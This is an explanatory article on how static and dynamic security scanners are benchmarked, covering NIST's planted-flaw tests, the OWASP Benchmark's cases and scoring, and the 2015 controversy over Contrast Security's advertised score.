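A tool can also do worse on real software simply because that software has more of the kinds of flaws that are hard to find. In the sixth exposition's version of Wireshark, the tools that found anything had a recall of at most 14% on buffer errors, but one reached 55% on initialization errors, where a program uses a variable before giving it a value.

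Small numbers explain some of the differences between programs, but not the main one. Three out of 14 flaws in Asterisk is 21%, and 12 out of 84 in Wireshark is 14%. With only 14 flaws, a tool that found three could have a true rate from about 8% to 48%, so the results give no reason to think that Asterisk was easier. Tool E's fall from 19% to 1% is harder to explain by chance. If only 50 of the 98 flaws in the two programs were of types it covered, a tool with a true rate of 19% would be expected to find nine or ten of them, and would find one or none less than one time in a thousand.

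That calculation treats the flaws as independent, but flaws in a single program often are not. If a Java analyzer does not understand the framework a web application runs on, it may miss every injection flaw in the application for the same reason. Something similar may explain Tool M's 0% and Tool L's 95%. Such results depend more on the number of programs tested than on the number of flaws in them, and NIST tested only a few programs.

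### Three commercial tools at West Virginia University

A university study that also used both planted and real flaws reached a similar result. In *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi tested three widely used, unnamed commercial analyzers. From Juliet they chose the largest set of CWEs that all three tools supposedly detected, which had 22 types of flaw in C and C++ (21,265 test cases) and 19 in Java (7,516 test cases).

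The tools fell well short of what their makers promised. Of the 22 C and C++ flaw types, all three tools found at least one example of nine, only one or two tools found examples of another seven, and none found any examples of the other six. In Java, all three tools found examples of only four of the 19 types, and none found any examples of two. The paper's abstract describes the six missed types as 27% of C and C++ vulnerabilities, which is easy to misread because the figure counts types, not individual flaws. A tool got credit for a type if it found one flawed function out of what could be hundreds.

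Overall recall was close to or below 50% for every tool. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi call this comparable to random guessing or worse, which is too harsh because a tool with 50% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a Youden index of 40, compared with zero for a coin flip. One of the three tools had a clearly lower false alarm rate than the others on C and C++. The differences in recall were not statistically significant, but the comparison covered only 22 flaw types in one language group and 19 in the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

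The researchers then ran the tools on three open-source programs with known vulnerabilities and inspected the output by hand. *Static Code Analysis* (Perhinschi, 2015), the thesis behind the study, gives the programs' sizes as 8,500 and 280,000 lines of C and 4.8 million lines of Java. The tools' performance on these programs agreed with the Juliet results, which supports the view that a tool that scores poorly on Juliet will also do poorly on real programs. However, none of the three tools had a high overall score on Juliet, so the study could not test whether a high score predicts good performance on real programs. It also could not test whether Juliet ranks tools correctly, because it found no reliable order in their recall.

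NSA had already found that Juliet was difficult for the tools of the time. At the workshop for the fourth exposition, it presented a test of nine tools on Juliet's C and C++ cases and eight on its Java cases. According to Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, the tools together missed 21% of the flaws in C and C++ and 27% of those in Java.

### Planting flaws in real programs

For the sixth exposition, NIST tried to combine realistic code and enough known flaws in one test. Staff collected the real flaws in several production programs and planted more alongside them. Toolmakers ran their analyzers in 2018 and 2019.

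NIST set stricter requirements to avoid disconnected snippets like those in STONESOUP. A planted flaw should use the program's existing data and control flow, look like a programmer's own mistake, and come with an input that triggers it. That input should be unusual, since developers would soon notice a flaw that almost any input triggered. Staff also had to keep one flaw from hiding another, because an analyzer may stop at a flaw that always crashes the program before the next can occur. They therefore placed flaws in rarely used functions and tested each new flaw with the inputs that triggered earlier ones.

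Wireshark gave the most direct comparison. Staff found 49 real flaws in an old version by searching its bug tracker, then added 26 of their own. They wrote a program to list promising places, such as loops that count downward through a block of memory, and edited the code by hand. Eleven tools analysed the result. Three of them found none of the 75 flaws, and the other eight did as follows:

| Tool | Real flaws found (of 49) | Planted flaws found (of 26) |
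|---|---|---|
| C | 9 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 8 |
| K | 5 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 9 |
| H | 3 | 9 |
| F | 1 | 11 |
| G | 0 | 8 |

On average, these eight tools found 9% of the real flaws and 29% of the planted ones. A mistake by NIST lowered the figure for planted flaws. Staff had made nine of these flaws by adding a large offset to a valid memory address, and they later concluded that an analyzer could hardly ever tell the resulting address from a valid one. Without those nine, the average would have been about 45%.

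Among the tools that worked, the number of planted flaws found was no useful guide to which tools would find more real ones, even though both kinds were in the same program. Tool F found the most planted flaws but only one real one. Tools B and K found the fewest planted flaws but were among the better tools on real ones. Across the eight tools, the two rankings run in roughly opposite directions. With so few tools and flaws this could be chance, so it doesn't show that a high score on planted flaws is a bad sign. The planted flaws did correctly identify the three tools that found nothing.

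Complexity explains much of the gap, because the planted flaws, apart from the nine impossible ones, tended to be simpler than the real ones. NIST rated each flaw's complexity by how hard it was to analyse. Flaws contained in a single function were usually rated low, and those that spanned several functions were usually rated medium or higher. The eight tools found on average 50% of the low-complexity flaws, 9% of the medium ones, 6% of the high ones and 1% of the extreme ones. Only 16 of the 75 flaws were low-complexity, but they accounted for two thirds of all correct reports.

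When the tools did find a flaw, they were also worse at distinguishing the flawed code from the fixed version if the flaw was real rather than planted. Together, the eight tools correctly reported real flaws 34 times, but in nine of those cases the tool gave the same warning about the fixed version. For planted flaws, this happened in four of 61 cases.

More automated injection produced odder flaws. NIST put 30 buffer errors into SQLite, a database engine, using an injection tool from GrammaTech. GrammaTech also sells a static analyzer and took part in the exposition. NIST states that the injector is independent of the analyzer and gave it no particular advantage, but readers can't check this because the tools are identified only by letter. A bigger problem was that 26 of the 30 flaws depended on a variable no attacker could control. For 14 of them, the repair turned the dangerous line into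 dead code, so a tool could pass the fixed version by ignoring that line. Delaitre and colleagues advise against treating the SQLite results as a measure of how tools perform on real software.

NIST's test on Sakai, a Java program for managing courses, had a weakness like the one in Juliet's safe code. NIST made 30 SQL injection flaws by replacing prepared statements with queries that concatenated user input, or by adding new queries of that kind. The safe version used prepared statements throughout, so a tool could separate the two versions by which method the program called. A fairer test would have kept the unsafe method in the fixed version but filtered the input properly. Tools that found anything in Sakai had discrimination rates of 40% to 67%. In DSpace, another Java program, the flaws let an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser, and the rates ranged from 0% to 87%, so an average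 of those rates would be of little use to a buyer.

Planted flaws can also be hard to find. NIST also used programs that specialists had written by hand for a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programs contained more than 370 planted flaws, and the tools that found any had a recall of only 1% to 13%, no better than on Wireshark's real flaws. Part of the difficulty was artificial, because the programs used their own versions of standard memory and text functions, which analyzers can mishandle unless configured for them. Even so, the low recall suggests that the planted flaws in Wireshark were easy to find because they were simple, rather than because they were planted.

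Delaitre and colleagues recommend that buyers test tools on their own code, using measures such as recall and the discrimination rate. That is sensible, but a buyer needs known flaws to calculate either measure. Security bugs that the buyer has fixed are a good source, since each comes with a vulnerable version and a repaired one.

### The Ockham criteria

The fifth and sixth expositions also had a separate track for sound analyzers such as Frama-C. A tool satisfies the Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria if its maker claims that its findings are always correct, it produces findings for most of the places where a given type of flaw could occur, and all its findings are in fact correct.

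NIST ran this track on Juliet and banned filters written for the test. The ban is meant to stop an analyzer from recognizing the suite's known cases, the kind of trick that The Shape of Code had described as obvious. The ban alone would not reveal a filter hidden inside a product, but in the sixth exposition NIST at least obtained a licence for Astrée and ran the tool itself.

A "finding" here is a definite statement that a flaw is present or absent. If a sound analyzer gives no warning about a place it has analyzed, the lack of a warning implies that the place is safe. In the sixth exposition, NIST therefore checked that each tool's warnings included every known flaw. An analyzer that warned about every line would pass that check. Only the second requirement would exclude it, because a warning that something may be wrong is not a definite finding. Frama-C was the only entrant in the fifth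 exposition, and it met the criteria. Frama-C and Astrée both met them in the sixth, after NIST had dealt with the errors that the tools exposed in Juliet.

Passing gives a buyer a different kind of assurance from a high score, because a sound tool's guarantee comes from mathematical reasoning that should apply to any program it can fully process. Juliet is used to check the tool for mistakes. The criteria do not limit false alarms tightly, though, and these can be a burden. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi describe an earlier comparison on industrial software at Ericsson, in which PolySpace Verifier, a sound analyzer, had a high rate of false positives. The other two tools, Coverity Prevent and Klocwork Insight, seemed to keep false alarms down by letting some flaws go unreported.

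### No recent results

NIST appears to have held no exposition since the sixth, whose workshop took place in September 2019. The report came out almost four years later (Delaitre, 2023), when the tested versions of the scanners were at least four years old. The results are therefore better evidence about the limits of planted flaws than about any product now on sale, and they include no scanner built on a modern language model.

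## The OWASP Benchmark

The OWASP Benchmark is a web application written in Java. Anyone can download it free, run a scanner on it and use a script to turn the scanner's report into a score out of 100. NIST, by contrast, took years to publish its results and withheld the products' names. The Benchmark's current version has 2,740 test cases, each a page with either one real flaw or one decoy. Because the pages respond to requests, people can use the Benchmark to test dynamic and interactive tools as well as static analyzers.

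### From 20,983 cases to 2,740

The project's archived wiki page, *Benchmark*, dates version 1.0 to 15 April 2015. That version had 20,983 cases in eleven categories of flaw, but it could test only static analyzers because the cases did not form a working application. Version 1.1, released in May, corrected some inaccurate cases and ensured that every category had both flaws and decoys.

The developers then turned the cases into an application that people could run and attack. They gave each case a user interface and worked to make every flaw exploitable in practice. A test version came out in August 2015 and the final version 1.2 on 5 June 2016. The US Department of Homeland Security supported the project financially.

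Version 1.2 covers the same categories as version 1.1 with about an eighth as many cases. The developers made it smaller because dynamic scanners send many requests to each page. On 20,000 pages, a scan could take far too long, run out of memory or overfill the scanner's database.

Even the smaller version is hard to scan. OWASP's developers could not scan all of it in one run with either Burp, a commercial scanner, or ZAP, a free one, because both eventually froze. They scanned one category at a time instead. In the master's thesis *Improving Burp Scanner using benchmarks and BChecks*, Dibbets (2024) reports that the Benchmark crashed repeatedly on Linux. Burp was trying to make pages run `ping`, a network command, and checking for a delay, but on Linux `ping` never stops unless the user sets a limit. Dibbets therefore ran those checks only on Windows. A dynamic scanner's low score can result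 from an incomplete scan, so a buyer should confirm that the scan reached every page.

*A Preliminary Study on Using Large Language Models in Software Pentesting* (Shashwat, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of flaws and decoys in each category of version 1.2. The CWE numbers come from *Explaining the Contributing Factors for Vulnerability Detection in Machine Learning* (2024).

| Category | CWE | What goes wrong | Flaws | Decoys | Total |
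|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 89 | input changes a database query | 272 | 232 | 504 |
| Weak randomness | 330 | an attacker can predict "random" numbers | 218 | 275 | 493 |
| Cross-site scripting | 79 | input runs as a script in a visitor's browser | 246 | 209 | 455 |
| Path traversal | 22 | input opens files outside the intended folder | 133 | 135 | 268 |
| Command injection | 78 | input changes an operating-system command | 126 | 125 | 251 |
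| Weak cryptography | 327 | the program encrypts data with an outdated method | 130 | 116 | 246 |
| Weak hashing | 328 | the program uses an outdated hash function | 129 | 107 | 236 |
| Trust boundary violation | 501 | input mixes with data that the program trusts | 83 | 43 | 126 |
| Secure cookie flag | 614 | the browser may send a cookie unencrypted | 36 | 31 | 67 |
| LDAP injection | 90 | input changes a search of a user directory | 27 | 32 | 59 |
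| XPath injection | 643 | input changes a query on XML data | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | | | 1,415 | 1,325 | 2,740 |

About 52% of the cases are flawed, so a scanner's precision will look much better on the Benchmark than on ordinary code. The suite also covers a narrow range of flaws. Secodis, a security consultancy, points out that it omits flaws such as missing authentication, faulty access control and insecure configuration. Secodis also criticizes the lack of cases built on common Java frameworks, although version 1.2 added a few SQL injection cases that use Spring.

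### A flawed page and a decoy

The first test case in version 1.0 is an LDAP injection. LDAP is a protocol for looking up people and accounts in an organization's directory. Slightly shortened, the flawed code is:

```java
String param = "";
for (Cookie cookie : request.getCookies()) {
    if (cookie.getName().equals("foo")) {
        param = cookie.getValue();
    }
}
DirContext dc = Utils.getDirContext();
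Object[] filterArgs = {"a", "b"};
dc.search("name", param, filterArgs, new SearchControls());
```

The page reads a cookie named `foo` and uses its contents as the search filter. Visitors can edit their cookies, so an attacker can supply any filter, such as `(objectClass=*)`, which matches every entry. To find the flaw, a static analyzer has to treat cookies as visitor-controlled input, follow the value into `param`, and identify `search` as a dangerous place for it to end up.

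A decoy looks much the same, except that the visitor's input never arrives. Shashwat and colleagues reproduce one such pattern. The code below applies it, with different names and values, to the careless query from the customer page described earlier:

```java
List<String> names = new ArrayList<>();
names.add("Jones");
names.add(input);
names.add("Smith");
names.remove(0);
String name = names.get(1);
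String q = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'";
```

Java numbers list items from 0. The program puts the visitor's input between two fixed names and removes the first name, which leaves the input at position 0 and `Smith` at position 1. It then takes the item at position 1, so the query looks for a customer called Smith whatever the visitor typed. If it took the item at position 0 instead, the page would be open to SQL injection.

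Many analyzers treat a list as a single container. Once the visitor's input goes in, they treat everything that comes out as dangerous, so they report both the decoy and the version with `get(0)`. To tell the two apart, an analyzer must track the order of the items and update it after each removal.

Other decoys require different kinds of analysis. In a command injection case that Shashwat and colleagues quote, the program uses the visitor's input only if 7 × 42 − 86 is 200 or less. The result is 208, so the program always uses the word `safe` instead, but an analyzer has to calculate the result to determine that. In a weak hashing case, the Java code contains only a setting's name, `hashAlg2`, and a separate configuration file sets its value to SHA-256, a strong hash function. An analyzer that reads only the Java file can't determine whether the case is vulnerable.

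ShiftLeft, which sells a static analyzer, found that the Benchmark's developers had assembled the 2,740 cases from reusable snippets, so the cases are less varied than their number suggests. Its analyzer raised 290 false alarms, all from three snippets: the list trick, a similar trick with a map (a table of named values), and a choice that depends on a letter in a fixed piece of text. More than a fifth of all the decoys therefore use one of these three snippets, and a vendor can remove hundreds of false alarms by adjusting its analyzer to handle them.

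ShiftLeft argues that tracking the contents of lists takes too much computation for something that rarely matters in real programs. ShiftLeft was explaining its own errors, but OWASP concedes that some tests may use coding patterns that are uncommon in real code. It also warns that most of the tests are much simpler than real applications. The Benchmark can therefore be too hard on a tool in some respects and too easy in others, and the overall score does not show which effect is larger.

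### From a tool's report to a scorecard

Each version of the Benchmark comes with a spreadsheet of expected results. Each row gives a test case's name, its category, whether the flaw is real, and the CWE number. In version 1.1, the row for `BenchmarkTest00001` reads `crypto`, `TRUE`, `327`, meaning that the case does use weak cryptography. In version 1.0, `BenchmarkTest00001` was the LDAP injection above, so scoring a tool's report against the wrong version's spreadsheet gives a meaningless score.

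The user runs the scanner and saves its report in a folder. A scoring program reads the report with a parser for that product's format and checks each test case. For a static analyzer, it looks for a finding in the case's source file, and for a dynamic or interactive tool, at the case's web address. The finding counts only if it is the type of vulnerability that the case is meant to test. The program calculates the Benchmark score from the true and false positive rates, then produces a chart, statistics for each category and a list of the tool's result on every case. *OWASP Benchmark results*, a page by the scanner vendor Fluid Attacks, describes the current procedure, which uses a plug-in for the Java build tool Maven.

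This method does not require the tool to identify the right line, and it ignores reports of the wrong vulnerability type. A scanner could report SQL injection on all 2,236 pages outside the SQL category without losing a point, although in practice an engineer would have to check each report. OWASP acknowledges the problem, which it says mainly concerns dynamic scanners, and has considered counting such reports as false positives.

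Published percentages are not always Benchmark scores. The developers of ZAP run their scanner on the suite every day, and in results from September 2026 it got 77% for command injection because it passed 193 of the 251 cases. It found 68 of the 126 flaws and raised no false alarms, so its Benchmark score for the category is 54. The 77% is higher because it also counts every decoy that ZAP left alone as a pass. A scanner that reported nothing would get 50% on that measure.

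ZAP's results also show that the decoys hinder dynamic scanners much less. A dynamic scanner doesn't have to work out what happens inside the list, because it can send an attack and observe that it has no effect. The Benchmark helps interactive tools in a different way, by including a crawler that visits all the test pages while the tool monitors them. As ShiftLeft points out, this removes the problem of coverage, a serious one in practice because an interactive tool cannot assess code that never runs.

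### Equal weight for unequal categories

ShiftLeft reports that the overall score is the unweighted average of the eleven category scores. The company had no obvious reason to misstate this rule, since it gave ShiftLeft's own analyzer a 75 instead of the 78 it would have scored with all 2,740 cases pooled.

The 35 XPath cases therefore count for as much as the 504 SQL cases, about 9 points out of 100. Missing one of the 15 XPath flaws costs a tool 0.61 points, while missing one of the 272 SQL flaws costs 0.03, so a single XPath flaw matters about 18 times as much. The effect is clearest with two imaginary tools that each have one blind spot and are otherwise perfect:

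| Tool | Average of categories | All cases pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Finds no XPath injection | 90.9 | 98.9 |
| Finds no SQL injection | 90.9 | 80.8 |

Most buyers would much prefer the tool that misses XPath injection to the one that misses SQL injection, since far more applications use SQL databases than XPath queries. Averaging the category scores rates the two tools as equal. Pooling the test cases ranks them correctly, but only because the developers happened to write more SQL cases, and it also gives weak randomness 14 times the weight of XPath injection. Neither method reflects how common or dangerous the flaws are in a particular company's software.

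Kiuwan, which sells another static analyzer, objects to weighting all vulnerabilities equally and has presented its own results with different weights. The objection is reasonable, but a vendor that chooses weights after seeing its results can choose ones that favor its product. A buyer can avoid this by deciding which categories matter before looking at any scores.

Equal weighting also rewards some fairly basic checks. In three categories (weak cryptography, weak hashing and weak randomness), whether a test case is vulnerable depends on which algorithm the program uses, not on where the visitor's input goes. A tool that got those three categories right and reported nothing else would score 27.

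### Disputes over the answer key

In a cross-site scripting attack, the attacker gets a web page to run a malicious script in someone else's browser. Early versions of the Benchmark included pages that copied a cookie's contents into their output without making them safe. OWASP marked these pages as decoys. To exploit one, an attacker would have to change a cookie in the victim's browser, which OWASP reasoned would itself require a cross-site scripting flaw. The LDAP page above is different because the attacker is the visitor and can send any cookie.

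The makers of Fortify, Burp and Arachni disagreed and told OWASP that cookies were a valid source of attack. They had a point, since an attacker who controls one subdomain of a site can sometimes set cookies for the others. OWASP decided that both sides had good arguments and removed the disputed cases on 25 August 2015 without settling the question. Scores from before that date are therefore based on some cases that later scores leave out.

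OWASP also kept its own view on headers, the lines of information that a browser sends with each request. It accepts only one header, `Referer`, which gives the address of the previous page, as a source of cross-site scripting. Cross-site scripting cases that use any other header are decoys. Other headers remain valid sources for attacks such as SQL injection, in which the attacker sends the request directly.

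The disagreement mentioned earlier, over unsafe code that nobody can exploit as written, affects many more cases, including the list decoy. The argument for reporting such code is that a later change to the program could make it exploitable. OWASP replies that an attacker can do nothing with the code as it stands, and that analysts short of time need to be able to set such findings aside. Juliet's answer key treats these cases as OWASP does. If a tool labels such findings separately, OWASP will adjust the scoring program to leave them out and document how others can do the same.

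Checkmarx, a vendor of static analyzers, raised a related objection about dead code. Its tool reports vulnerabilities in code that can never run, such as a block that begins `if (0>1)`, because in the company's experience security experts expect to see them and make developers fix them. The Benchmark counts these reports as false positives. OWASP's page includes Checkmarx's instructions for turning them off, but elsewhere says that the Benchmark contains no dead code, at least not intentionally. Checkmarx seems to be right that the suite contains some, since the decoy with the visitor's input uses that input only if 208 is no more than 200, but this doesn't settle whether a tool should report it.

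In *Java SAST Benchmarks*, Tristant disputes the trust boundary cases. Tristant is a researcher at Sonar, the company that edited Juliet's C# answer key. Test case 00031 stores the visitor's input in the session, the server's record of that visitor, under the name `userid`. If the application later used `userid` to decide who was logged in, the visitor could impersonate somebody else. Tristant changes the name to `lang`. If the program uses that value only to remember a preferred language, it is probably harmless, but the input follows the same path. A tool that reports the first version will generally report the second too, unless it guesses from the name.

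The argument for OWASP's answer is that programmers who mix trusted and untrusted data eventually lose track of which is which. However, test case 00031 never uses `userid` after storing it. OWASP counts the case as a real flaw because of what other code might do, yet it counts the list decoy as safe even though a small change could make it dangerous. Sonar leaves the trust boundary cases out of its own list of expected findings, but a tool that ignores them can score at most 91 on the official scorecard.

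### Who may publish a score

OWASP asks anyone who publishes results to describe the tool's version and installation, all the configuration needed to run it, and any changes to its default security rules. It also asks for steps that others can easily repeat. OWASP will not recognize results that are hard to reproduce, but it cannot stop a vendor from advertising them.

The project aims to compare tools largely as they come out of the box. Testers can switch on a test of cookies and headers, but an extensive effort to teach the tool about the application is not acceptable. Yet to speed up a ZAP scan, OWASP itself suggests turning off all but four types of attack and telling the scanner which database, operating system and web server to expect. OWASP acknowledges on the same page that turning off so much is "a bit like cheating" and that a fair comparison would leave everything on.

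OWASP published the scores of free tools by name but not those of commercial ones. It had obtained results for commercial products from vendors and through trial licences, but warned that a product's licence was likely to forbid releasing its score. It therefore published an average for six commercial static analyzers, along with a scorecard for each under a label such as SAST-01. According to ShiftLeft, the six scored between 17 and 33 on version 1.1. Three of them scored below 27, which a tool could get by judging only the choice of algorithm. ShiftLeft also lists the products thought to be among the six, but it names seven, so readers can't match the scores to the products.

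Secodis criticizes the project for showing results from different versions of the benchmark together. In ShiftLeft's table, the commercial tools' scores come from version 1.1 and the free tools' scores from version 1.2, so small differences between free and commercial tools mean little.

The licence terms also skew which scores become public. A vendor can publish its own product's score, but the licence may forbid a customer or researcher from publishing a worse one. Most public scores for named commercial products are therefore ones that vendors chose to release. Buyers can run the Benchmark themselves during a trial and keep the results internal, but they should check the licence before sharing them with anyone else, including a consultant.

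### The project today

Version 1.2 is still the latest numbered release, ten years after it came out. OWASP had planned a version 1.3 with new types of flaw, more cases built on popular frameworks, and web services. It also asked for volunteers and more leaders, but the project still depends heavily on one person. OWASP's *BenchmarkJava*, a project page from early 2025, credits project leader Dave Wichers with 403 of the 591 recorded changes to the code. The most recent was in December 2024.

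OWASP has since split the project, keeping the original suite in a repository called BenchmarkJava and the scoring and crawling tools in another called BenchmarkUtils. These tools also work with other suites built in the same style. By November 2025 there was also BenchmarkPython, a runnable web application in Python. According to Kiuwan, the project's website no longer provides tool comparisons.

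The Java suite remains in regular use. ZAP runs against it daily, and *QASecClaw* (2026), a study of whether language models can reduce false alarms from static analyzers, uses version 1.2 as its test set. The suite's age makes it convenient for comparing new results with old ones, but the code in version 1.2 can change. The project's GitHub instructions define the current version as whatever the repository contains, so two people who download it in different years may get slightly different code under the same number. Repeating a test exactly therefore requires a record of the revision used.

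## The 2015 dispute over Contrast Security's use of the OWASP Benchmark

In September 2015 Contrast Security, which sells an interactive testing tool, began advertising its score on the OWASP Benchmark. The Benchmark was five months old, and OWASP did not introduce the project to its wider community until 24 September, the day after Contrast's press release. Rival vendors and OWASP members objected to the advertising, and by December OWASP's board had demoted the project.

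Contrast also sponsored OWASP. OWASP (2015) announced the sponsorship in January, noting that corporate members provided a third of its funding and that it did not endorse commercial products. The same announcement included Contrast's claim that its product was up to ten times more accurate than the competition.

### What Contrast advertised

The public argument began in Dark Reading, a security news site, where Jason Schmitt had criticized interactive testing. Schmitt ran HP's Fortify division, which sold a static analyzer. Jeff Williams, Contrast's chief technology officer, replied on 22 September with *Why It's Insane To Trust Static Analysis* (Williams, 2015). He argued that static tools need experts to run them and can raise thousands of false alarms, each taking ten minutes to several hours to check. As evidence that the tools were inaccurate, he cited the Benchmark, on which the best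 of them scored in the low 30s out of 100.

Contrast's own score appeared the next day in a press release, Contrast Security's *US Department of Homeland Security-funded project documents weak performance of application security* (2015):

| Product | Advertised accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contrast Enterprise (interactive) | 92% |
| Best commercial static analyzer | 33% |
| Best free static analyzer | 33% |
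| Best free dynamic scanner | 18% |
| Best commercial dynamic scanner | 17% |

The department funded the Benchmark, but the official quoted in the release said only that the project could stimulate improvements in security tools, and did not mention Contrast or any score.

The word "accurate" makes the gap look larger than it is, because a reader could easily take "33% accurate" to mean that a static tool is wrong two times out of three. The percentages are Benchmark scores, which OWASP itself calls accuracy scores. On a suite where half the cases are flawed, a tool judges (1 + score) / 2 of the cases correctly, with the score written as a fraction. A tool that scores 33 therefore gets about two thirds of the cases right and one that scores 92 gets about 96% right, so Contrast's lead was still large.

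The release also described a test with over 21,000 cases, but Contrast's score almost certainly came from a much smaller one. Contrast Security's *Accurately Assessing AppSec with the OWASP Benchmark Project* (2016), a later technical brief, says that support for interactive tools arrived with the test version of 1.2, which had about 2,700 cases. The brief also gives two scores for FindBugs, a free static analyzer, with its security plug-in: 32 in one chart and 11 in another, which is for the test version of 1.2. It does not explain the difference, which could come from the version of the suite, the version of the plug-in or both.

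By December 2016, when Contrast last updated the brief, its advertised score had risen to 100%. The brief still compared this with the best static and dynamic scores from September 2015, 33% and 18%, although OWASP had by then published several versions of its results for the FindBugs plug-in and ZAP to show how the tools were improving. Contrast did not say in the brief whether its extra eight points came from a better product, different settings or changes to the suite.

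Contrast was also the only commercial vendor that had agreed to let OWASP share its results. The advertisement therefore compared one named commercial product with unnamed ones, and a buyer could not tell whether the static analyzer that scored 33% was Fortify or another product.

### Why the Benchmark suits interactive tools

In a real application, someone has to log in, fill in forms with sensible data and visit the rarely used pages before an interactive tool can check the code behind them. The Benchmark's easily reached pages and its crawler remove nearly all of this work. OWASP supplies scripts that start the application with Contrast's monitoring software attached, although it also provides scripts for several free static analyzers.

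The flaws are also easy to observe from inside a running program, because each usually shows up at a single dangerous call, such as a database query or a hash function. An interactive tool can monitor these calls and check what reaches them. In the list decoy described earlier, for example, it can detect that the query contains `Smith`, which did not come from the visitor. It can also detect the use of SHA-256 without having to find the setting in a configuration file.

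Many serious flaws are harder to detect this way. If a page lacks a permission check, there may be no dangerous call to watch, only an ordinary query that the wrong person was allowed to make. The Benchmark has no such cases. It also has no stored cross-site scripting, in which the application saves an attacker's script and later sends it to other visitors, so a tool doesn't have to connect what happens in separate requests.

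Part of the tool's advantage would carry over to a customer's application. In a webinar excerpt that Contrast reprinted in the brief, Williams attributed the low false positive rate to the tool's reporting only behaviour it has observed. Information from a running program does settle questions that a static analyzer can only estimate. The complete coverage is artificial, however, because few companies have a script that visits every vulnerable page.

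Datadog later reported 100% for its own interactive tool too, which suggests that the benchmark's design helps interactive tools in general. ShiftLeft's static analyzer later scored 75%, so 33% was not a limit for static analysis.

### Veracode's objections and the reply on coverage

A day after Williams's article, Veracode published a comment on the argument. Veracode sold static and dynamic testing and disclosed that it also resold Contrast's product, so it had a commercial interest on both sides. It welcomed the Benchmark but called it early work that did everyone a disservice by suggesting that one kind of tool could solve the whole problem.

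Its main objection was to the supplied script. Veracode proposed multiplying an interactive tool's score by the share of code that testers exercise in practice. With its example share of 65%, Contrast's score of 92 would fall to about 60. This correction is right if flaws and decoys are spread evenly through the code. An interactive tool reports neither in code that doesn't run, so its recall and false positive rate would then shrink by the same factor, as would its score, which is the difference between them.

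Even so, 60 is well above 33. Coverage would have to fall to about 36% to erase Contrast's lead, so the script alone cannot explain the advertised gap. The effect of poor coverage could be worse than calculated, though, because untested code may well have more flaws than the rest. The static analyzers' score of 33 would probably change on real software too.

In his article, Williams had already answered the point about coverage. He argued that users of an interactive tool decide which code to exercise and can measure their coverage with ordinary testing tools. If their tests cover too little, they can run a crawler or record a script that replays a visit. According to Williams, static analyzers also have gaps, which are harder to see. He wrote that they fail to follow data through large libraries and, without warning, stop analyzing code that is too complicated.

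This argument works well for a company with thorough automated tests. Veracode's correction would leave Contrast with a score of 83 at 90% test coverage, but only 28 at 30% coverage, slightly less than the best static analyzers had scored. A buyer should therefore measure its own coverage before relying on an interactive tool's Benchmark score.

The two companies also disagreed about what interactive testing can find. Veracode said that interactive testing misses hard-coded passwords and time bombs (malicious code that waits for a certain date or event), and that it suits mobile apps and programs in PHP or COBOL poorly. Williams said that Contrast combined methods, using static analysis for flaws such as hard-coded passwords. The Benchmark is a Java web application with none of these flaws, so its results could not resolve the disagreement.

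Veracode also complained that some published comparisons omitted which version of the Benchmark each tool had run on. It likened this to timing some cars on a 21-mile track and others on a three-mile track, then dividing the longer times by seven. Contrast's release gave no version for any of its scores.

Veracode's last objection was to the scoring formula. It considered finding a flaw much more important than avoiding a false alarm, at least up to a point, and wanted OWASP to publish the detection and false-alarm rates without combining them. Contrast's brief defends the formula by arguing that a false alarm takes about as long to investigate as a real flaw, so each false alarm should cancel out one flaw found. That reasoning works only when half of the suite's test cases are flawed. Real code probably has far more safe places than flawed ones, so the formula may be too lenient on false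 alarms, which is the opposite of Veracode's complaint. Publishing both rates would help in either case, because buyers could then decide how much each kind of error matters to them and account for how common flaws are in their own code.

### The ties between Contrast and the project's leader

Dave Wichers led the Benchmark and had worked with Williams for years. Williams co-founded the consultancy Aspect Security in 2002 and became its chief executive, according to Contrast Security's *Leading the charge*. Wichers was another co-founder and was still the firm's chief operating officer in 2014, as OWASP AppSec APAC's *OWASP Top 10 2013* (2014) shows. Wichers writes in his OWASP wiki profile, *User:Wichers*, that he and Williams set up the OWASP Foundation in 2004 and that he sat on its board until the end of 2013. Williams chaired OWASP for eight years.

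According to citybizlist's *Contrast Security raises 16m Series B*, Williams and Arshan Dabirsiaghi, both former leaders of Aspect, founded Contrast in 2013. Contrast's website also has an author profile, *David Wichers*, which calls Wichers a current OWASP board member and so probably dates from 2013 or earlier. None of these pages mentions Wichers having a job or financial stake at Contrast, but short biographies often omit such details.

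Contrast addressed the matter publicly in its October 2015 webinar, when the moderator asked Williams about his involvement. Williams said that he had not been part of OWASP's organization since he stepped down as chair in 2012, and that the Benchmark was Wichers's project. He said he knew Wichers very well but rarely saw him now. He also pointed out that anyone could inspect the test cases and reproduce the results. This is a fair answer to a suspicion of faked scores, but it does not address the concern that a test's designer might, without any dishonesty, choose cases that suit a kind of tool he knows well and thinks highly of.

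OWASP's board asked Wichers about a conflict of interest. The agenda for its meeting that day, OWASP's *October 14, 2015* (2015), lists questions from board member Michael Coates and responses from Wichers under the item "Benchmark Project Controversy". The agenda links to these texts, but neither it nor OWASP's later public statement quotes or summarizes them, so the public record doesn't show what Wichers said.

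The same is true of the objections from Simon Bennetts, who led ZAP. The agenda links to a message from him without describing it. Bennetts also had a stake, because ZAP was the free dynamic scanner that had scored 18%. In a general caution published later, the ZAP project says that some test applications contain flaws that are extremely unlikely in real ones or that an automated dynamic scanner cannot realistically find. The caution does not single out the Benchmark and is not evidence of what Bennetts wrote in 2015.

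### OWASP's response

OWASP (2016) gave its account in a statement of 5 January, signed by its executive director, Paul Ritchie. In October several board members met the Benchmark's leaders and representatives of "the vendor involved", whom the statement does not name. They expressed deep concern about the marketing and the project's neutrality. In November the board held a two-hour meeting on the issues.

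The agenda for the board's 9 December meeting set aside five to ten minutes for the Benchmark, but Sokol (2015), a board member, asked for at least 30 in *Talk:December 9, 2015* and expected Bennetts and others to speak. The board decided to move the Benchmark back to incubator status, the lowest of OWASP's three levels for projects, until it had several supporters in the community and was independent of vendors. The board applied the same two requirements to all OWASP projects. OWASP also planned to overhaul its rules on companies' use of its name.

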